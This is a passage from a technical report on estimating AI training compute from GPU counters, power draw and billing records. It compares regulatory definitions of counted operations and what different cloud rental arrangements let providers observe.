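Missing readings can cause larger errors. NVIDIA's developer tools use the same counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's collection while a developer profiles a program. While paused, DCGM returns blank values. Some chips also cannot read certain counters at the same time, so DCGM switches between them and can return zeros if the provider requests readings too often. A provider that treats these blanks and zeros as idle time will underestimate the computation. It should record them as gaps in coverage and estimate the missing periods separately.

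### The number format is missing

OFU is a percentage of what the chip could do, and the tensor counter registers activity without regard to the number format. To convert the percentage into operations, the provider has to choose a peak throughput. For an H100 with an OFU of 40%, the two most likely choices give:

BF16: 0.40 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 396 × 10¹² FLOP/s

FP8: 0.40 × 1,978 × 10¹² ≈ 791 × 10¹² FLOP/s

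For 1,000 such chips over 30 days, the total is either 1.0 × 10²⁴ or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On a GB200, the highest possible total is four times the lowest, because the nominal NVFP4 peak is four times the BF16 peak. In compute accounting, this ambiguity can outweigh all the other errors in the measurement. It doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants to know how well a cluster is running, because the percentage is enough for that.

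If the provider knows the format, the conversion works reasonably well. Pedersen and colleagues measured the speed of large matrix multiplications on a GB200 in three formats, relative to TF32. BF16 was 1.78 times as fast, FP8 3.27 times and NVFP4 6.10 times. The ratios calculated from OFU and the official peaks were 1.85, 3.51 and 6.75. These are too high by 4%, 7% and 11%, so the estimate becomes somewhat less accurate as the formats get smaller.

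Large training runs often combine several formats, which means that no single peak applies. For these, Pedersen and colleagues define an effective peak:

P = (F₁ + F₂ + …) ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

F₁ is the number of operations in the first format, P₁ is the chip's peak in that format, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Dividing F₁ by P₁ gives the shortest time the chip could take to perform those operations, so the formula divides the total number of operations by the shortest time the chip could take to complete them all.

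Suppose that a GB200 performs half its operations in BF16, with a peak of 2,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and half in NVFP4, with a peak of 10,000 × 10¹². The effective peak is:

1 ÷ (0.5/2,500 + 0.5/10,000) = 4,000, in units of 10¹² FLOP/s

The simple average of the two peaks, 6,250, is 56% too high because the chip spends most of its time on the slower format.

The team applied the formula to a training run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. Over 711 hours, OFU and the utilization reported by the training software differed by less than one percentage point on average. The developers switched to BF16 alone several times while looking for faults. The number of operations per second stayed roughly the same, but OFU rose because the tensor cores needed more cycles for the same work. A provider that used one fixed peak for the whole run would have wrongly recorded an increase in computation.

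The formula requires the number of operations in each format, which in this case came from the training software. An independent cloud company does not have this information. It would be enough to know how the active tensor time divides among the formats. In the example above, the GB200 spends 80% of its active time on BF16 and 20% on NVFP4, and an ordinary weighted average gives the same effective peak:

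0.8 × 2,500 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 4,000

A separate activity counter for each format would therefore solve the problem, but NVIDIA's monitoring software separates tensor activity only by instruction family. NVIDIA's catalogue has one counter for all tensor activity and others for four families: HMMA, which originally stood for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic; IMMA, which covers integers; and DMMA and DFMA, which cover 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, which lists the readings available from its driver library, has the same four families. Neither list has a separate entry for FP8 or FP4.

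The Kempner Institute's guide lists a counter for FP8, called QMMA, to be displayed "if available". The counter may exist only in some software versions or on some chips. The guide also assigns DMMA to 32-bit formats, which conflicts with NVIDIA's usual naming, so its list is weak evidence that a provider can rely on an FP8 counter.

Counters for each instruction family would not completely solve the problem either, because the circuit that does the work does not always match the format the developer chose. Pedersen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix software sometimes sends TF32 operations to kernels that make heavy use of the 16-bit circuits.

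NVIDIA's profilers can count the operations in each format directly, and the padding correction relied on such counts. But someone has to attach a profiler to each program, and profiling slows the program down, so profilers are unsuitable for monitoring a cluster continuously. Their counts also need checking. In an early experiment, Marius Hobbhahn used a profiler to measure the utilization of a P100, a chip without tensor cores, while it trained 13 image-recognition networks. The profiler missed some operations and counted one operation 16 times. After he removed the duplicates, most networks showed a plausible utilization between 30% and 75%, but two came out below 4%, which he attributes to further counting errors.

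A provider can ask the customer which formats it used or report a range of estimates, from the slowest plausible format to the fastest. The counters remove the uncertainty about utilization, but the uncertainty about format remains as large as in a theoretical estimate.

### Memory traffic and traffic between chips

A provider that cannot read the tensor counter can use memory traffic as a rough indication of computation, because a chip has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can multiply them. The provider estimates the number of operations by multiplying the bytes moved by the operations the workload performs per byte.

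The number of operations per byte varies greatly between workloads. Multiplying two 16-bit matrices with n rows and columns takes 2n³ operations. If the chip reads both matrices once and writes the result once, it moves 6n² bytes, so it performs n/3 operations per byte. That is about 1,365 when n is 4,096 and about 171 when n is 512. The same memory traffic can therefore mean eight times as much computation in one workload as in another.

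Memory traffic cannot be converted to operations at a fixed rate. In NVIDIA's A100 example, an extreme case, the memory counter showed 0.000 while the tensor cores ran at about 253 × 10¹² FLOP/s, apparently because the test program worked on data already inside the chip. Real training uses memory much more.

The memory counter is also a rough measure of traffic. It shows the share of cycles in which data moved, which the provider has to multiply by the memory's maximum speed to get bytes. In practice, the reading reaches a maximum of around 80%.

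Traffic between chips depends even more on how the developer has organized the work. In the simplest form of distributed training, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the chips exchange the adjustments they have calculated and average them. The size of this exchange depends on the number of parameters, while the number of operations also depends on the amount of text in the step. If the developer doubles the text per step, the computation doubles but the exchange stays the same size.

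To estimate the number of operations from network traffic, the provider would need to know how much text the customer processes in each step and how the model is divided among the chips. Traffic is more useful for attributing computation to a particular task. Chips that exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals are probably working on the same task, and the timing of the exchanges shows when that task started and stopped.

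### Power draw

Power is easier to measure than anything inside the chip. DCGM reports both the current draw of each GPU and the total energy it has used since the driver last loaded, and a provider can also attach a meter to the server's power supply. A chip uses more power when it calculates, so in principle:

operations = (energy used − energy used for other purposes) ÷ energy per operation

The "other purposes" include keeping the chip switched on and moving data. Datasheets don't list the energy used for these purposes or the energy per operation, which depends on the chip and the number format. So the provider has to calibrate the formula by running workloads whose operations it can count.

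A server's rated power is a poor substitute for calibration. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server rated at 10.2 kW never drew more than 8.4 kW during training. Its median draw was 7.9 kW, at an average GPU load of 93%. Someone who assumed that a fully occupied server draws its rated power would conclude that this one always had spare capacity.

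Two small experiments tested how accurately the size of a training run can be estimated from power and traffic readings. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small NVIDIA GPU. A researcher trained small language models of different shapes on random data and recorded power draw and memory activity. The estimator took the total energy used, subtracted the energy drawn at idle, a fixed overhead and an amount for memory traffic, then divided the rest by the energy per operation.

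Of 26 model configurations, 21 kept the GPU busy at least 80% of the time. The researcher calibrated the estimator on 14 of these, tested it on the other seven, and repeated the procedure with 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%, and overestimates and underestimates nearly balanced out. But in 59% of the splits, the estimator was off by more than 10% on at least one of the seven test configurations.

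In 2026, the same researcher moved to a computer with two V100s, once a standard chip for training large models. The estimator now had a third signal, the traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Each chip held a copy of the model and exchanged adjustments with the other after every step. Software calculated the true number of operations from the dimensions of each matrix multiplication, so the count excluded padding.

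The researcher kept the 88 configurations that passed the same 80% test and ran each one ten times. The configurations varied in model width and depth, text length and the amount of text per step, but all used 16-bit numbers. The researcher calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest, again with 200 random splits. Testing on configurations left out of the calibration matters because a provider would not have seen its customers' models before.

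| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals and the duration | 10.4% |

Removing the memory and traffic readings made the simple formula more accurate. The researcher concluded that power meters might be enough, without equipment to monitor the connections between chips. That would make measurement much easier, but the most accurate version still used all three readings. A plausible explanation is that memory and traffic contain some information about the number of operations, but the relationship is too complicated to describe with a fixed amount of energy per byte.

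A median error of 10.4% also means that half the configurations had a larger error. The simple formula with all three signals was more than 20% off for many of them. The errors depended on the shape of the model, so they would not cancel out across a large cluster of thousands of chips training the same model. If the formula's estimate is too low on one chip, it will probably be too low on all of them.

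The experiment did not include a theoretical estimate with one fixed utilization for comparison. All the runs lasted about equally long and kept the chips busy, so such an estimate might also have come fairly close. This makes it hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the power readings. When the researcher ran workloads designed to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%.

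The experiment's two V100s are also very different from a modern data center. Together they have a 16-bit peak of about 250 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a quarter of a single H100's, and draw at most about 600 watts. The largest training runs draw more than 100 megawatts, over 150,000 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. The V100 supports neither FP8 nor FP4, so the experiment could not show how well power readings work when the provider does not know the format. It also used no network between servers and divided the work between chips only in the simplest way.

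At that scale, it also matters where the measurement is taken. The experiment used sensors on the GPUs. A meter on a whole server also picks up the general-purpose processors and fans, and a meter on a building picks up cooling and every other customer's machines. A provider could calibrate the method on its own servers with known workloads, but would have to repeat this for each type of chip and server. Nobody has yet shown that the 10–15% errors from two chips would hold for a cluster of thousands.

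## Which operations belong in the count

Chip counters register the work that the tensor cores do, whether or not it contributes to the finished model. Even a perfect reading can therefore differ from the figure a developer reports, because "the compute used to train a model" can mean any of these quantities:

- executed operations, which the chips actually performed
- required operations, which the model's mathematics calls for
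- counted operations, which a law or guideline includes in the total

Counters measure executed operations and an architecture-based count estimates required operations, but a legal threshold applies to counted operations.

### Required operations

Training a dense transformer requires about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each parameter and token, the forward pass takes two operations and the backward pass takes four. The backward pass takes twice as many because it involves two calculations, each the same size as the forward pass. One determines how to adjust each parameter, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, counts four operations instead of six for a frozen parameter. Frozen parameters don't change during training, so the two operations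 that calculate an adjustment aren't needed.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because the computation it takes depends on the length of the text. Leaving it out often makes little difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

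Attention takes a larger share in smaller models. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter model on texts of similar length, 8,192 tokens, and counts the operations per token as:

6 × 7.50 × 10⁹ + 12 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The first term covers all parameters except a lookup table for the input tokens. The second covers attention in 32 layers, each with 32 parallel units of width 128. Attention makes up 22% of the total. The simple formula, applied to all 8.03 billion parameters, gives a result 17% lower than that total. By convention, the longer formula counts attention between every pair of tokens. Language models normally relate each token only to earlier ones, so efficient software can skip about half of the attention work. The chips would then execute about 11% fewer operations than the longer formula gives.

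The European Commission's guidelines recommend the simple formula for some large dense models. Under a footnote's definition, a model is large if it has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For Hu's model, one-twelfth of the input length is 683, so its 8 billion parameters easily qualify it as large, even though its attention compute is far from negligible. The footnote should probably refer to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. Hu's model has a width of 4,096, only six times 683.

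### Recomputation and other extra work

During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all can take more memory than the chips have. Developers can instead discard most of them and run the forward pass again just before the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes this as necessary for reasonably large models when developers divide the layers among groups of chips.

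With full recomputation, the chips execute 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 operations per parameter and token, although the mathematics requires only 6. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

Required: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Executed: 8 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A perfectly accurate counter gives a total one third higher than the number of operations training requires, because it includes recomputation. In this case, the higher total puts the model above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to leave out recomputation, and the total without it is below the threshold.

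The extra work is not always this large. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) found that full recomputation made NVIDIA's training runs take 30–40% longer. They removed over 90% of that extra time by dividing more of the activations among the chips and recomputing only selected parts of the attention step. For a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, MFU rose from 42.1% to 54.2%. MFU leaves out recomputation, so the chips had been executing operations at about 56% of their peak before the change. A counter would have shown almost the same reading before and after, even though training became 29% faster.

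Pedersen and colleagues found the same effect in an 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and video, which ran on 256 GB200s. The training software reported a utilization of 26%, but the counters showed 34%. The software's formula had left out the recomputed forward pass, and including it raised the figure to 33%, which resolved the discrepancy for the engineers. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the original 26% was the better basis, and the counters overstated the training compute by about 31%.

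Padding usually adds much less, about 2–5% on average for large matrices. Developers may also pad short examples with blank tokens to make all examples in a batch the same length, and the chips process those tokens too. *Innata-0* (2026) gives a text-to-video model's utilization, excluding padding and recomputation. It was 25% for the main network alone and 31% with a frozen network that compresses each video for the main network. Training required the frozen network's output but did not change its parameters. Including this network raises the operation count by 23%, and whether to do so depends on the purpose of the count.

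Chips also do work that isn't needed to produce the final model. Developers try out ideas on smaller models, run evaluations, and sometimes throw away training steps after a fault, as Reflection did with Beam. An architecture-based count leaves all of this out because it starts from the tokens the finished model learned from. The provider's counters include it, but the readings don't show what the work was for.

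### What the rules include

The Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To find out whether a model poses systemic risk, developers have to use a broader, cumulative figure, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Under both definitions, an operation counts the same whether the chip performed it on 16-bit or 4-bit numbers.

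Erben and colleagues, including Heim, proposed a narrower rule for the cumulative figure. They count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and computation that produces training inputs dependent on the model's current state. The second kind made up most of the computation for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only parameter updates would have captured about 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues include the self-play because the moves reflected the program's current ability and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

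The two rules differ mainly on work done with other models. These models may generate training material (synthetic data), serve as the "teacher" that a "student" model learns to imitate (distillation), or score answers so that training can favor the better ones (reward models).

| Computation | Commission's cumulative figure | Erben and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes in training | Included | Included |
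| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded data | Excluded if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not required | Excluded |
| Training a teacher model | Not required | Excluded, but running the teacher during distillation counts |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | Not required | Excluded unless the two models train each other |
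| Training models that a developer later joins into a mixture-of-experts model | Included for all of them | Only the largest amount included |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Not required | Excluded |
| Recomputing activations | Not required | Not addressed, but the formula leaves it out |

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those 10. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, none of it counts if the data would be equally useful for another model. They argue that a company that generates its own data should not have a higher compute figure than one that buys the same data. They also point out that developers discard very different proportions of their samples, so there is no standard amount of compute per sample. But they acknowledge that the AI Act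 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, which supports the Commission's reading.

The amounts can be significant. In an article written with policy specialists at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for the language model phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, though it considers phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model spent 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on private synthetic data and kept a tenth of it. Evaluations and failed experiments took another 10²⁴ FLOP, and padding added 3% to the training run:

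| Computation, in 10²⁴ FLOP | Executed | Counted by the Commission | Counted by Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required operations in training | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Recomputed forward passes | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Padding | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic data, kept | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Synthetic data, discarded | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15.4 | 11.0 | 9.0 |

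This model is above the threshold under the Commission's rule and below it under Erben and colleagues' rule. The results differ because the Commission's total includes the discarded data and would be only 9.2 × 10²⁴ without it.

Combining finished models can produce an even larger gap. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count 10²⁵ FLOP because the combined model mostly uses abilities that the ten models already had, though they concede that developers might exploit this rule to hide compute. The Commission counts the training compute for all the weights in the combined model, which totals 10²⁶ FLOP.

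Neither rule counts the compute used to train a separate teacher model. Epoch AI and its coauthors warn that this omission makes training compute a worse guide to what a model can do. Their example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

This exemption could make a large difference to the count for Beam. After pretraining, Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. If the chips were in use throughout, this took more than twice as much chip time as pretraining. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection trained expert models in this phase and then merged them by distillation. The Commission's rule includes an expert's training if the final model started from that expert's weights, but the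 developer might be able to leave it out if the final model only learned from the expert's outputs.

A compute provider can't apply either rule using hardware counters alone. Erben and colleagues note that hardware measurements do not distinguish between training techniques that share the same chips. The developer would have to run the techniques on separate machines or supply its own records.

### Comparing counters with developers' figures

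Developers' own figures can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with MFU for 608 training jobs that a research group at NVIDIA ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 chips. The training software, Megatron-LM, supplied the operation counts for MFU. For OFU, the team read the counters every 30 seconds and averaged the results across each job's chips.

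Averaged over all jobs, MFU and OFU were almost identical, at 25.1% and 25.0%. But for individual jobs, they differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical value. Their correlation was r = 0.53, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The two figures agreed best for large jobs. In every group with at least 768 chips per job, the average difference was below five points, compared with 12 points for the 48 jobs on 16 chips.

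The team investigated the largest disagreements and found two errors in how Megatron-LM counted operations. The errors affected 82 jobs, and excluding those jobs raised the correlation to 0.78.

One error appeared in a job on 288 chips, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. The model reduced each token's representation from 2,048 values to 512 before sending it to the experts. Megatron-LM assumed that the experts worked with all 2,048 values, which inflated the count about threefold. It reported a utilization of 54%, so the job looked like one of the most efficient on NVIDIA's clusters. The counters showed 26%. With a corrected formula, the software's figure fell to 18%. For one day on 288 H100s, the three percentages correspond to:

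| Source | Utilization | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, original formula | 54.27% | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Counters | 25.58% | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| Megatron-LM, corrected formula | 18.45% | 4.5 × 10²¹ |

The counters still showed 39% more operations than the corrected formula, and the cause is unclear. Full recomputation would raise 18.45% to 24.6%, and about 4% of padding would explain the rest, but the numbers alone are not enough to confirm this.

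The other error affected models that combine several types of layer, including Mamba layers, an alternative to attention that uses less compute. Megatron-LM counted every layer as if it used attention followed by a dense network. In one case, it reported a utilization of 24.5%, compared with 15.6% from the counters. After a correction, utilization in later runs of a similar model on 1,536 chips was about 18% by the software's count and 18.6% by the counters.

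Pedersen and colleagues conclude that significant disagreements consistently came from the software's formulas and not from the counters, and the cases they traced support this. But about one in six of the jobs outside the 82 also differed by more than ten points, and the two known errors do not explain those differences.

The two figures agreed much more closely in the training run on 6,144 GB200s, differing by less than one percentage point on average. At individual moments, their correlation was only 0.72, because clock readings fluctuate and the workload passes through different phases. The correlation rose to 0.98 when the team averaged the figures over each of the run's 174 jobs. These averages matter more for compute accounting, since the aim is a total over days or weeks. However, this was a favorable test, because the team included only jobs with frequent data from both sources.

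### Empirical compute as an upper bound

Heim and colleagues describe empirical measurements as an upper bound on the compute a workload used, because some measured operations may have served another purpose. The corrected examples fit this. The counter figure for the image and video model was 34%, compared with 33% from the software, and the counter figures were also higher than the software's in the 288-chip job and the later runs with Mamba layers. But the bound holds only if the measurements are complete and the provider converts them correctly.

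Gaps in coverage can make the total too low. With full recomputation, the chips execute eight operations for every six that the model requires, so readings that cover at least 75% of the work would still reach the required number. Without recomputation, a gap of a few percent could bring the total below that number. The provider can restore the bound by assuming 100% utilization wherever readings are missing.

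Assuming the wrong number format can have a larger effect. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model trained it in FP8 and the provider assumed BF16, the provider would calculate 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third less than the model required, instead of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The provider could avoid this by using the peak of the fastest format, but the bound would be looser. Estimates from power draw can be too high or too low, so they need a margin for error to serve as an upper bound.

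The provider also has to measure every place where the workload ran. This is harder for counted operations than for executed ones, because a developer may generate synthetic data with a model that another company hosts. If the data is private, the Commission's rule counts the operations that produced it, even though the training provider cannot measure the chips they ran on. The provider's total can therefore be a valid upper bound on what its own chips executed and still be lower than the figure the developer has to report.

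## What different compute providers can observe

Which readings a provider can access depends on how it rents out its hardware. For example, a customer who rents a whole chip often controls the software that reads the chip's counters.

### Four layers of data

Heim and colleagues sort the technical data about a workload into four layers: billing records, cluster-level data, node-level data, and the customer's own code and data. Their assessment draws on providers' privacy policies, other public information, and six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

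Every provider has the billing records behind theoretical compute, which customers can hardly alter.

Providers can make rougher empirical estimates from cluster-level data, such as power draw and traffic between servers, which they already collect to maintain their machines. Customers can distort this data, for instance by deliberately choosing an inefficient algorithm, but Heim and colleagues suggest that the wasted computation may be enough to deter them when a training run costs tens of millions of dollars.

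Node-level data describes activity inside a server, such as how busy the chips' cores are and how much data moves through their memory. It gives the most accurate empirical estimates, but there is less clear evidence that providers collect it. The interviewed providers often used cluster- and node-level data to understand and optimize customers' workloads, but the paper does not break this down by provider or by type of reading. It treats core utilization as widely collected, but describes counters for each number format as an unusual degree of monitoring for an individual customer. A provider would need those counters to reliably convert utilization into a number of operations. Heim and colleagues also considered detecting training by checking whether a model's parameters change in memory, but judged this impossible with the tools of the time.

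A provider could use the customer's code and data to calculate the workload's computation from the model's architecture. Providers deliberately avoid collecting this information, and look at it only when the customer permits it, when they need to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them.

### Virtual machines

Cloud companies typically rent out virtual machines. A program on the physical server, called a hypervisor, presents some or all of the hardware to the customer as a separate computer. With GPU pass-through, the provider assigns an entire physical GPU to one virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that only the driver inside that virtual machine then has access to the GPU. DCGM, NVIDIA's tool for reading the counters, relies on this driver, so the provider cannot simply run it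 from outside the virtual machine.

Providers therefore offer monitoring software that runs inside the customer's machine. On Google Cloud, the customer installs the Ops Agent on each virtual machine, using administrator rights. The agent reports GPU utilization and memory use to Google's monitoring service. It includes readings from the hardware counters only if the customer also connects it to DCGM.

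A Microsoft support page describes a similar arrangement on the Azure cloud. Tensor activity is available inside the virtual machine, but it reaches Azure's monitoring service only after someone sets up a program to export it. DigitalOcean's *How to Enable GPU Metrics on GPU Droplets with DCGM* shows that customers keep control even when the software is preinstalled. The company's ready-made systems for AI work come with a configured agent, but the agent collects GPU readings only from the address in its settings, and the customer can edit the list of readings to export.

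A customer who controls the monitoring software can turn it off without slowing down the workload. This weakens the assumption that hiding computation makes a workload slower. The provider would notice missing readings but might not notice false ones that look plausible.

Providers can observe more through the hypervisor on AMD's chips. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* marks the momentary activity of each compute core as available both to the hypervisor and on servers without one. The share of the chip that each process occupies is available only on servers without a hypervisor. Core activity shows how busy the chip is, but like NVIDIA's "GPU utilization", it does not directly count operations.

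Providers may also be able to observe workloads on NVIDIA's chips without going through the virtual machine. Server motherboards usually contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own network connection. Technicians use it to update firmware, check temperatures and control power remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur list GPU performance counters among the information a BMC can normally access.

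Power and traffic readings are well documented for this route. NVIDIA's manual for its Mission Control data center software lists power draw, energy use and voltage for each GPU in a GB200 system, and the data each NVLink connection sends and receives. NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the documentation for a power management tool, describes collecting power readings and performance data through the BMC on several generations of servers, starting with the H100.

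The evidence for tensor activity is less direct. A configuration file that Google published for the management controller of a GB200 includes a set of NVIDIA's GPU performance monitoring (GPM) readings. Wassermann and colleagues list tensor activity among the GPM readings available since the H100 generation. Together, these sources suggest that a provider could measure tensor activity without entering the customer's virtual machine, but they don't show that any provider does this for its customers.

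### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a customer's code and data from the provider. The server's processor isolates and encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA has supported this since the H100 generation, on servers with suitable Intel or AMD processors.

In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's chips disable their performance counters, because an attacker could use the readings to infer what the chip is doing. They also restrict the BMC to basic information about the card's health, so neither the BMC nor software inside the virtual machine can read the counters. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but re-enables the counters. The customer can check which mode is active by requesting a signed report from the hardware, so a provider could not secretly switch modes to monitor a customer who checks.

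The provider still has its billing records, and it can measure the power drawn at the server's supply and the volume of traffic leaving the server. Since it sets up the confidential virtual machines, it also knows which customers' counters it cannot read.

Confidential mode slows training, which affects who is likely to use it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that works on confidential AI computing, found that it reduced training throughput by 18–32% on Blackwell, the GB200's generation of chips. A developer would therefore need 22–47% more chip time for the same run. Using confidential mode to turn off the counters would make the run more expensive and increase the theoretical compute calculated from the provider's billing records.

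Confidential mode can slow inference much less than it slows training. NVIDIA measured minimal slowdown on its Blackwell Ultra chips once a large language model was running steadily. Tinfoil found that the delay between output tokens increased by about 1% to over 100%, depending on the software and on how many requests the system handled at once. Customers with well-optimized inference software therefore have less reason to avoid confidential mode than customers who train large models.

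Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer might also use confidential computing to prove how much computation a training run used without revealing anything else. In 2024, they considered this use less explored than confidential testing of finished models.

### Other rental arrangements

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a physical server without the provider's hypervisor and manages all the software on it, while the provider still controls the network. Heim and colleagues consider core utilization and performance counters difficult for the provider to collect in this case. A provider that retains access to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) might still be able to read them, but it is not established that bare-metal providers do so.

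A managed service gives the provider more control over the software. The clearest documented example is Microsoft's managed version of Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across servers. Its fully managed GPU servers, a feature still in preview, include DCGM readings with little setup by the customer. These readings help customers find faults and use their servers efficiently, but it is unclear whether Microsoft also examines them. The service manages servers in general, so it is limited evidence about services that run the training itself.

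DCGM works only with NVIDIA's GPUs, so it cannot monitor Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Google and Amazon design both their chips and the software that manages them, so they are probably well placed to build in their own monitoring. However, it is not established whether they read the chips' counters while an outside customer is using them. This matters for large developers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 chips made up about half of the power capacity that Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

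In colocation, the customer installs its own servers in a building whose owner supplies space, electricity and cooling. The owner can meter the electricity but does not run the servers, so it would normally need the customer's cooperation to see any counters. For compute accounting, the customer is the compute provider because it runs the hardware.

A developer with its own data center can potentially see all four layers, including the code. It can compare counters with an architecture-based count and knows which workload each chip was running. But no independent company holds a second set of records. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer that is also its own compute provider has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely, and they compare the problem to that of corporations that run their own banks. They suggest protecting whistleblowers or having regulators inspect directly.

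| Arrangement | Access to chip counters | Other data the provider can use |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs | Through software in the customer's machine; possibly through the BMC | Billing records, power, network traffic |
| Virtual machine with AMD GPUs | Core activity available to the hypervisor | Billing records, power, network traffic |
| Confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs | None in full confidential mode | Billing records, server power, traffic volume |
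| Bare metal | Difficult; use of the BMC not established | Billing records, power, network traffic |
| Managed service | Automatic collection on Azure's managed GPU servers; the provider's own use not established | Billing records, power, network traffic |
| Google TPU or Amazon Trainium | Not established | Billing records |
| Colocation | Normally only with the customer's cooperation; actual practice not established | Electricity use |
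| Developer's own data center | Available if the developer collects them | All four layers |

The interview findings from Heim and colleagues are therefore better supported for power and traffic than for counters. Their conclusion that providers can often collect node-level data is still plausible, but the documented way to collect it on rented virtual machines depends on the customer's cooperation.

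### Missing data inside one company

A company with access to the hardware and code may still lack the figures. Only about a fifth of workloads on the NVIDIA clusters that Pedersen and colleagues reviewed reported MFU, because each training program has to calculate how many operations it performs and send the result to a reporting tool.

Adding the remaining workloads would have required code changes across hundreds of users and configurations. NVIDIA's infrastructure team turned to the counters because they work without changes to the training code and also cover inference.

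A regulator who receives a compute figure from a developer that runs its own hardware should consider what the figure includes. If the developer added up only what its training software reported, the total may leave out most of the computation. The chip counters can measure the rest, but only if someone stored the readings while the workloads were running.

### The privacy objection

Detailed readings can reveal something about a customer's work even if the provider never sees the code. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that collecting and analyzing some node-level metadata could expose details of the customer's data. NVIDIA's precautions support this concern. The company disables the counters in confidential mode, restricts them to administrators by default "for security reasons", and warns administrators that opening them to other users is a security risk.

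Heim and colleagues reply that the readings are essentially metadata, much of which providers already use to maintain and optimize their services. They want providers to state in their terms of service what they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. They think this would probably not require major changes to existing policies.

NVIDIA's practice shows what such a policy could look like. The company's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data that its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service collects from enrolled machines, with a reason for each item. The service records descriptions of the machines and regular readings from DCGM.

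The reply is convincing for power and network readings, which a provider needs to run a data center. It is weaker for counters broken down by number format, since Heim and colleagues themselves call that level of monitoring unusual. The fact that a provider already collects readings also does not justify every later use of them. A customer may accept technicians using the readings to find a faulty chip but object to the provider giving them to a government.

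This objection applies less to compute accounting, which can estimate the number of operations from a total for each day or rental. Such a total probably reveals far less than readings taken every second, and a provider could calculate it and then delete the detailed record. Workload classification is harder to reconcile with privacy because it depends on patterns over time. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could analyze such data themselves and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

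### Estimates from outside

Researchers without access to bills or counters can estimate how much hardware a developer uses. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a method that does this for five leading developers, based on power capacity, cloud spending and chip sales. It expresses the result in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's peak 8-bit throughput with the H100's 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

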